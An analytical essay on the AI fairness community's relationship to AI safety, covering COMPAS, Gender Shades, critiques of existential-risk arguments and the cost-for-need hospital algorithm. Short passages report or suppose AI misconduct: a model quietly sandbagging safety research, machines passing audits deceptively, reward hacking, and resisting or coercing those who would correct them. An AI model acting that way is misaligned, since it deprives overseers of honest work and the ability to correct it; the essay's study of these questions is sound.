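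A second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.3. The test correctly rates 210 of the 300 who will reoffend as high risk, and wrongly gives that rating to 90 of the 700 who will not, a false positive rate of about 13 per cent. The test catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a high-risk rating is equally likely to be correct in both. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high risk if they are in the first group.

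A designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13 per cent, but only by changing how often a high-risk rating is right or how many reoffenders the test catches. If the test still caught 70 per cent of reoffenders, a high-risk rating would have to be right about 84 per cent of the time in that group and 70 per cent in the other, so judges would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on race. If a high-risk rating were still right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, the test would have to miss 70 per cent of the first group's reoffenders.

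Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tests that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people in each group whom the test gives a 60 per cent risk, 60 per cent should reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- People who will not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
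- People who will reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. They can approximately hold only if one of those special cases approximately holds. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result applies equally to human decision-makers, so a court cannot avoid it by getting rid of the software.

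Somebody therefore has to choose which errors to accept and who will suffer from them. Chouldechova argues that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and that the same score can affect people differently depending on how it is used. A high-risk rating may lead to a longer sentence in one place and to help with avoiding reoffending in another.

Within a year of a news story, researchers had turned a complaint about one county's courts into theorems that other people could extend. Lack of mathematical skill therefore cannot explain why the fairness and accountability community did not work on superintelligence. Its members could make a vague worry precise, and they applied that skill to a problem in a real institution.

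### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began her best-known project as a graduate student at MIT after she had trouble with face-detection software. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of photographs used to test the accuracy of facial analysis programs. About 80 per cent of the people in one collection and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well. They then assembled a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries elected many women and had populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin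 type on a six-point scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru divided into lighter and darker halves.

In the spring of 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
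| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall, the products were right about 88 to 94 per cent of the time, which a company could have advertised as a success. But women with darker skin made up 21 per cent of the collection and accounted for well over half of each product's mistakes. Comparing results only by gender or only by skin colour would have hidden how badly the products did on this group.

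Some African parliaments had published poorer portraits than the European ones, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, which had good portraits and members with a wide range of skin colours. All three products again did worst on darker women, and Microsoft's product made errors only on them. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself was necessarily the cause. Darker skin may go with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the photographs the companies had used for training. They also acknowledged that sorting everyone into male and female ignores transgender people and much else about gender.

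The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test in August 2018, all three had released new versions. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 21 percentage points to less than 2 at Microsoft, from 34 to 4 at Face++, and from 34 to 17 at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. This pattern suggests that publicly naming the companies helped, though they may have been about to improve their products anyway.

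IBM later stopped making facial recognition software and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* by the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the companies that the project had tested also promised, to varying degrees, not to sell facial recognition to the police. The protests that followed probably influenced those promises at least as much as the study did.

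### The program and the people around it

In ProPublica's data, 61 per cent of men with high-risk scores went on to reoffend but only 48 per cent of women did, so a judge who took the score at face value would overestimate a woman's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it, so further work on the algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

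Many fairness researchers concluded that they should study the whole *sociotechnical system*, meaning the program together with the people who use it, the rules they follow and the people it affects. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and four colleagues gave the best-known statement of this view at the community's 2019 conference. They described five mistakes, or "traps," that engineers make when they try to build fairness into a program without considering the rest of the system.

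The *framing trap* is to study too small a part of the system, for example by checking whether a score is fair without asking what judges do with it. Engineers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a program to a setting it does not suit, for example from parole to sentencing. In the *formalism trap*, they treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness, although a defendant may also want to hear the reasons for a decision and have a chance to dispute them. The *ripple effect trap* is to forget that a new tool changes the people around it. A judge who can point to a score may become less willing to release defendants who score high. The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the solution must be technology. If a county is worried about defendants missing court dates, it might do better to pay their bus fares.

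This view explains the COMPAS case better than the theorems alone. Chouldechova, as well as Kleinberg and colleagues, showed that somebody has to choose between kinds of error. Selbst and colleagues would ask who made that choice in Broward County and whether defendants had any say in it.

The approach also has drawbacks. A careful study of one county takes a long time, and its findings may have little bearing on the next. The approach is also less efficient when thousands of companies build products on the same language model, because a fault in the model will appear in many of those products, and an engineer may find it sooner by examining the model directly.

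### The community today

The community has grown and now studies a wider range of harms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,775 papers from the community's two main conferences, ACM FAccT and AIES. They sorted the risks into 60 narrow categories, including biased automated decisions, emotional over-reliance on AI, and the abuse of the low-paid workers who label data. Some papers now cover *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which people used to associate with safety research.

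A comparison of AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers found that the ethics papers mostly dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. Only safety researchers tried to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The sample would not include an AI ethicist who did so in a book or at another conference, but the subject is clearly unusual at the community's own meetings.

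For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 78 per cent of ethics papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 per cent of safety papers. Part of this difference comes from the classifier's instructions, which described ethics papers as research on harms to people and groups.

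Investigations of real systems shaped the community's idea of harm much more than they shaped its daily work. About 69 per cent of ethics papers used automated measurements, but only 5 per cent drew on deployed systems, 5 per cent on audits and 10 per cent on data from participants. These rates are several times higher than in safety research, yet most ethics papers do not resemble ProPublica's investigation. One likely reason is that an engineer with a public dataset can test a fairness method in weeks, while a reporter may need months to get records from a sheriff's office.

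### What the community could see, and what it could easily miss

In their best-known work, fairness and accountability researchers identify victims, take their evidence from systems in use, ask who holds power, and look for remedies in audits and law. Each of these practices has helped them find harms that others had overlooked, but each also makes certain dangers harder to study, including those that would matter most if Yudkowsky were right.

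Looking for identifiable victims reveals bad treatment that a good average would hide. Before ProPublica's analysis, a court could have accepted a test that was right about 60 per cent of the time without noticing the 805 black defendants it had wrongly rated higher risk. But ProPublica's table leaves out anyone robbed or attacked by a person rated low risk. Those victims matter too, and Chouldechova cites estimates that courts should treat missing a reoffender as 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

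Comparing groups also makes it hard to detect a harm that falls on everyone alike. A program that failed equally often for every group would pass a test of equal error rates, however dangerous its failures were. Although extinction would harm everyone alike, fairness researchers can reasonably reply that real disasters seldom do, since poor people are usually more exposed to hazards such as floods and have less money to recover.

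Evidence from deployed systems is especially useful because people who disagree can check it. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about what fairness required, but they could argue over the same records. Bringsjord and the people who expected human-level machines had no comparable way to settle their dispute. Other researchers used evidence from a deployed system to show that a health-care program had wrongly treated low past spending as a sign of low need.

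The drawback is that somebody must use the system before the evidence exists. ProPublica needed two years of arrest records for each defendant, and by then judges had already made their decisions. There are no records of a harm that has never happened, so it has to be estimated in other ways. Engineers who license a new kind of nuclear reactor, for example, estimate the danger of a meltdown from the reactor's design and from tests of its parts.

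Fairness researchers have sometimes used tests to predict harms. Buolamwini and Gebru tested facial analysis products on portraits of politicians, and warned that errors could lead to false accusations when the police used such technology. In January 2020 the Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after a facial recognition program misidentified him. But the researchers were predicting what familiar institutions would do with an existing technology, and much less evidence of that kind was available about a machine that nobody had built.

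Asking who holds power helps to explain why a fault lasts. A company has little reason to look for errors that cost it nothing, and a defendant who cannot see the formula can't easily find them. The question is useful when one party gains from a system and another suffers, but less useful for the accident that Yudkowsky feared, in which a machine's owners lose control of it and suffer with everyone else. A researcher who began by asking who profits might assume that the owners would keep control of the machine, but AI safety researchers dispute whether they would.

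Audits and laws have the best practical record of the approaches in this section. A company can ignore a philosopher's argument more easily than a comparison of its error rates with its competitors'. But an audit can leave the larger harm of surveillance unaddressed, because a facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone is also a more effective surveillance tool. Many in the community recognized this and campaigned to stop sales to the police as well as to reduce errors.

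An audit also works best when outsiders can access the product, know what to measure, and have time to publish before the product does too much damage. Microsoft could repair its classifier after the first results, but nobody could correct an irreversible mistake that way. A capable machine could also behave well just for the audit, as it could for the Moral Turing Test. Regulators can require tests before a product goes on sale, as they do for medicines, and many AI ethicists want them to. Even then, the people who design the tests need some idea of what could go wrong. If a harm has never happened, someone has to work that out without victims or records to consult.

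## Why many AI ethicists rejected existential-risk arguments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter.

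They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, blamed present harms on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called for regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

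The reply drew on several arguments that AI ethicists have also made separately, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common complaint is that attention to extinction takes resources from people whom AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. Some people who fear extinction have given grounds for the complaint. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

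Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
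3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They doubt both premises. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check its examples.

| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They were already powerful, and companies in industries such as tobacco have usually played risks down |
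| Companies turn discussion towards the future | OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company's agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Later events have weakened the reply about politicians. Silva and Oduro cite announcements by the governors of California and New York in 2025 as part of a shift in policy towards catastrophic risk. They also point to the frameworks in which AI companies list the capabilities that would require extra safeguards. Most of these, with the exception of NVIDIA's and Cohere's, cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. The frameworks show what companies count as a catastrophe, but they don't show that companies would have set thresholds for discrimination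 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

As for the second premise, attention is not a fixed quantity. A frightening story about AI might make people more worried about everything AI does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the possible effects of AI.

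As intended, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted *P* value accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. By the usual standard, a value below 0.05 means that chance would seldom produce such a result.

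| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
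| Their impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was a decrease. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every kind of outcome. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

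This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes further and treats the experiments as disproving the distraction claim. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

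The experiments cannot show whether existential risk takes money from other work, because survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget. The answer probably depends on the funder. A philanthropist who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent it on pandemics rather than fairness. A government institute with a fixed staff may have to drop one subject to take up another.

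Conference papers give a rough idea of where researchers' effort went. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of all papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But the number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Safety research therefore did not shrink AI ethics, although AI ethics might have grown faster without it.

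### Systems that do not work

Michigan once used a program called MIDAS to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such cases to argue that people who discuss the dangers of AI too often assume that it works.

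Raji and colleagues call concern about losing control of AI "extremely premature" because many products on the market cannot do what their sellers claim. They argue that people who worry a machine will pursue the wrong goal are assuming that engineers can build machines that reliably pursue any goal at all.

They drew their evidence from a public database of more than 800 AI controversies, selecting 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 where the technology itself had failed. Some products were built for impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Others had design faults, broke down in conditions their makers had not expected, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. New York's transport authority reportedly went ahead with facial recognition after the technology failed every time in a trial.

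Raji and colleagues criticized their own community just as harshly. They complained that auditors of hiring software usually check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can pick good employees.

The cases show that AI fails in many ways, and that the failures ruin lives. They don't show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues chose cases where something had gone wrong. We also can't learn much from a bad fraud detector about the most capable systems of its day, let alone later ones.

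The argument also leaves out part of what safety researchers fear. They worry about a machine that does exactly what it is told, but also about one that learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it skilfully. Muehlhauser and Helm's story of a tank detector that had learned to recognise shadows is a harmless example. Such a machine has failed by its makers' standards, but whether it is dangerous depends on how good it is at what it does instead.

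The best AI systems have since become very good at many tasks. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The functionality argument is still very useful to a state agency considering buying a fraud detector, but it is now a poor reason to dismiss the fear of losing control of the most capable models.

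Some prominent critics do not accept this. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to any coherent set of technologies that exists now or will exist soon. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru still describes the industry's products as "faulty, unreliable systems" and thinks claims of existential risk are overblown. Mitchell co-wrote a position paper (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) arguing that the widespread emphasis on artificial general intelligence is bad for AI research. None of the three, who all co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had obviously moved towards the existential-risk framing after three years of rapid progress. This suggests that AI's weakness was never their only objection, or that they think the progress is much smaller than it looks.

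### Harms that nobody can test

AI ethicists' best work rests on victims and records, and many of them think policy should too. Hanna and Bender, writing in *Scientific American*, want solid research to guide AI policy and keep it focused on "not using this technology to hurt people". An extinction has no records. The argument from evidence can be put like this:

1. Public money and attention should go mainly to dangers for which there is good evidence.
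2. Nobody can observe or test a takeover by a superintelligent machine before it happens.
3. So it should not compete with dangers that people have already documented.

The philosopher Huw Price rejects the first premise. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, but its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

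Price uses commercial aviation as a rough guide to the risk people will accept, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He thinks the acceptable risk should be lower still for a danger to the whole species. Even a one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, so a critic would need to be extraordinarily confident that the danger was imaginary to dismiss it.

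One objection is that engineers can measure rockets, while nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers often have to use experts' rough judgements. Another objection is that someone could justify almost any demand by inventing a big enough disaster. Price replies that this doesn't apply to AI because experts' estimates of the probability are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent.

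Price is right that the danger deserves attention, but by such a low standard, many other possible disasters do too. The standard also does not determine how much to spend on each or which remedies would help. Some remedies might make things worse. Silva and Oduro argue that fear of an AI apocalypse has encouraged some people to try to build superintelligence before anyone else does. If they are right, spreading the fear does some harm, and someone who counts only the deaths it might prevent will overestimate its value.

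The second premise is partly wrong. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its supervisors or resists being switched off, even though nobody can run a trial of human extinction. OpenAI, for example, discovered that one of its models had quietly done worse work on safety research. This is evidence about one step in the argument that a later model might take over, though it does not show that one would.

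The critics can fairly complain that little of this evidence has reached the main conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, only 28 were mainly about controlling models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons, while 761 were mainly about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The count misses much of safety researchers' newest work, which they publish on their own websites. Interpretability might also help to reveal a scheming model. Still, an ethicist who searched peer-reviewed conference papers for evidence of the most alarming dangers would have found little.

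### Who gains from the fear?

Gebru also objects to who is spreading the fear. She told Democracy Now! that the heads of AI companies are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves. She calls this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the whole story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres, AI weapons and the executives' growing fortunes.

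The fear that AI could end the world might help the companies that build it, but it can also cost them money. Investors may like to hear that a product is that powerful, and politicians who share the fear may think that only the company's own experts can write the rules. But a government that took the fear seriously might forbid companies to train their next model, which is what the pause letter's organisers wanted. Some insiders have given up good jobs over it. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence.

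The resignation doesn't refute Gebru, because a sincere researcher and a cynical marketing department can work for the same company. But the danger could be real even if the company is cynical, just as smoking kills even though companies that sell nicotine gum profit from people believing it. A speaker's interests matter most when we have to take their word. They are a good reason to discount an executive's estimate of the chance of doom, and a problem for Price, who relies on expert judgement. They matter much less for an argument that readers can check for themselves, such as the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

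The statement that harms follow from "the acts of people and corporations" suggests another way to avoid the subject of superintelligence. If people cause the danger through carelessness, greed or gullibility, regulating them should be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this is nearly true by definition, because almost any disaster with a machine can be traced to some human mistake. Somebody would still have to study the disasters so that regulators know which mistakes could be fatal.

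### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more ambitious explanation of the fear, tracing it to a group of overlapping movements. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the community that Yudkowsky founded), effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these movements tend to expect that technology will transform humanity, or to give great weight to the distant future. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the idea grew out of work with Gebru on how a "constellation of ideologies" had influenced AI.

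*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's summary of its 2024 paper, argues that the values behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by selective breeding. It claims that many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among the people building such systems. According to the paper, the results harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape accountability.

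Silva and Oduro build on this argument. They expected a field with these origins to overlook harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community in its title or abstract. This is partly because their definitions normally class research on social bias as ethics. They tried to correct for this by also recording the words each abstract used. Only three of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in the language of safety.

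Their most telling examples are measures meant to make AI safer. Several papers, for example, found that filters for toxic language harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as a problem of ethics rather than safety. A safety researcher who never hears about such results may keep recommending the filters. The figures do not show that eugenics is the cause, though, since fields commonly divide up their subjects.

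Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the world. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets.

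Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever she thinks of the distant future, because she and her children would die. This seems right as a defence of the worry, but it is less convincing as an account of how people came to believe the forecast, since a community's shared hopes and reading can affect which forecasts its members find plausible. Even if we knew exactly how they came to believe it, we still wouldn't know whether it was true.

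### Ethicists who disagree with each other

The critics hold different views. Torres used to be a longtermist and, according to Brennan, supports a possibly permanent moratorium on AI research. That is much stricter than the six-month pause that Gebru and her colleagues criticised. Joy Buolamwini criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), but she also discusses lethal weapons. Swoboda and colleagues complain that she moves between these weapons and slower kinds of harm without clearly separating them.

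Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two communities to set out where they disagree and work together on the problems they share. They think open confrontation can be useful because it reveals whose evidence counts and who pays for the research, but that it easily turns into attacks on people's motives. They found that very few papers from either community discuss the dispute. "Stochastic Parrots" is therefore a poor guide to what the average contributor to FAccT thinks about extinction, and that contributor may have no particular view on it. Some philosophers think the harms AI ethicists study could gradually add up to an existential catastrophe.

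### A reaction to something that already existed

By 2023 the critics were arguing with a movement that had offices, donors and access to politicians. The Musk Foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Fairness researchers had no earlier period in which to consider existential risk undisturbed, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months before their first workshop in Montreal.

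Much of what these ethicists said makes sense only as a reaction. They could complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms only because people were already talking about extinction. Gebru's complaint about marketing applies only if companies use that fear to sell things, and the TESCREAL argument applies only if there is a movement with a history to trace. Without Yudkowsky, some of the targets would have remained, since Bostrom and the transhumanists did not depend on him. But the ethicists would have been arguing with different people, perhaps with less funding, and some ethicists might have been more willing to listen.

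The objections about evidence and functionality are more informative, because an ethicist could have made them to anyone who raised the danger. Allen and Bringsjord had made similar objections to other people years before. Fairness researchers would therefore probably have been sceptical of superintelligence in 2015 or 2020, whoever had brought it up. The objections are less informative about 2026, because better machines and new tests would probably have weakened both by then.

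The quarrel may also have kept some ethicists from asking who could stop a large model that acted by itself. Gebru and her colleagues were warning about the dangers of ever larger language models in 2021, before most people had heard of such models. Researchers who were already asking who would answer for a model's mistakes might have gone on to ask how it could be stopped. They might also have waited until a model acting by itself had hurt somebody, as their methods encouraged them to do.

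AI ethicists' response to a warning from outside the movement would be better evidence. The nearest case is that of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Silva and Oduro report that when *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks Gebru had written about, Hinton answered that machines replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Ethicists who heard his warning were also being told that their own subject mattered less, so the case is not a clean test.

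## Problems both sides share, and how far apart they publish

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers may be working on the same technical problems, even though they quarrel in public. If fairness researchers came across some of AI safety's problems in their own work, people did not need Yudkowsky to notice them. The best candidate for a shared problem is a very common mistake, in which a designer wants one thing but gives the machine a goal that is easier to measure, and the machine achieves that goal instead.

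### Cost in place of need

Many American hospitals give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. The industry estimates that health systems apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at one large teaching hospital by comparing 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white ones.

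The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues found that black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

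To estimate how many places black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They took a white patient above the cut-off and a black patient below it, swapped them if the black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

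The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The software therefore underestimated black patients' needs relative to those of white patients, and someone who checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

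In the COMPAS dispute, unequal base rates forced a choice between kinds of error, but here there was a fairly easy remedy, which was to predict something else. The researchers trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the program predicted | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs due to the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
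| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Chronic conditions that flared up | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of black patients, and made the program only somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores.

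### The cleaning robot

Three years earlier, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had described the same mistake in general terms. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a machine might do harm that its designer did not intend, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because this is the quickest way to reach the dirt.
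- **Reward hacking.** Its designer rewards it for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should put aside things that people may have lost, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with new ways to mop and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learns to clean offices and then uses the same methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

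One version of reward hacking is especially close to the hospital's mistake. A designer notices that a robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues call this an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The hospital used cost to measure need, and the robot's designer used bleach to measure cleaning. Both relied on a measure that usually matched their goal, even in cases where it didn't.

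The hospital's software, however, had the wrong objective without hacking it. It only made predictions, and it did not widen the gap between cost and need that was already in the records. The robot does widen the gap between its reward and actual cleaning, because it looks for whatever earns the most reward, and pouring bleach away is easier than cleaning.

The two cases also differ in whether the machine can resist correction, which matters more for the founder claim. The hospital's software had no incentive to keep predicting cost, and anyone with the data could train a replacement, as Obermeyer and colleagues did three times. Amodei and colleagues warn that a machine that has found an easy source of reward "won't be inclined to stop". If a person hands out the reward, the machine even has a reason to coerce that person. They suggest leaving deliberate weaknesses in the system as trip wires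 to alert people when the machine starts cheating, but admit that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise and avoid them.

A fairness researcher could reasonably reply that people can resist correcting a machine. Predicting cost suited hospitals that wanted to save money, and it was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Such resistance can keep a bad program in use for years, but publicity or a new law can overcome it. Neither would necessarily work on a machine that could outwit regulators.

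The hospital also had a better target available, since its records included patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Other researchers have since built a tool, AEquity, to help choose between such targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the tool needed records from only 1,024 patients to pick the least biased of the three targets. Nobody has comparable data on what humanity wants from a superintelligence.

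### Did they find it independently?

Amodei and colleagues did not come to the problem independently of Yudkowsky's circle. They acknowledge that MIRI had studied some of the same issues, though "at a more philosophical level", and that the Future of Humanity Institute had worked on how machines might learn people's preferences. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the work of Paul Christiano, one of the six. But the six left superintelligence out of their argument because they thought extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative discussion. They wanted problems that an ordinary machine learning researcher could start experimenting on at once.

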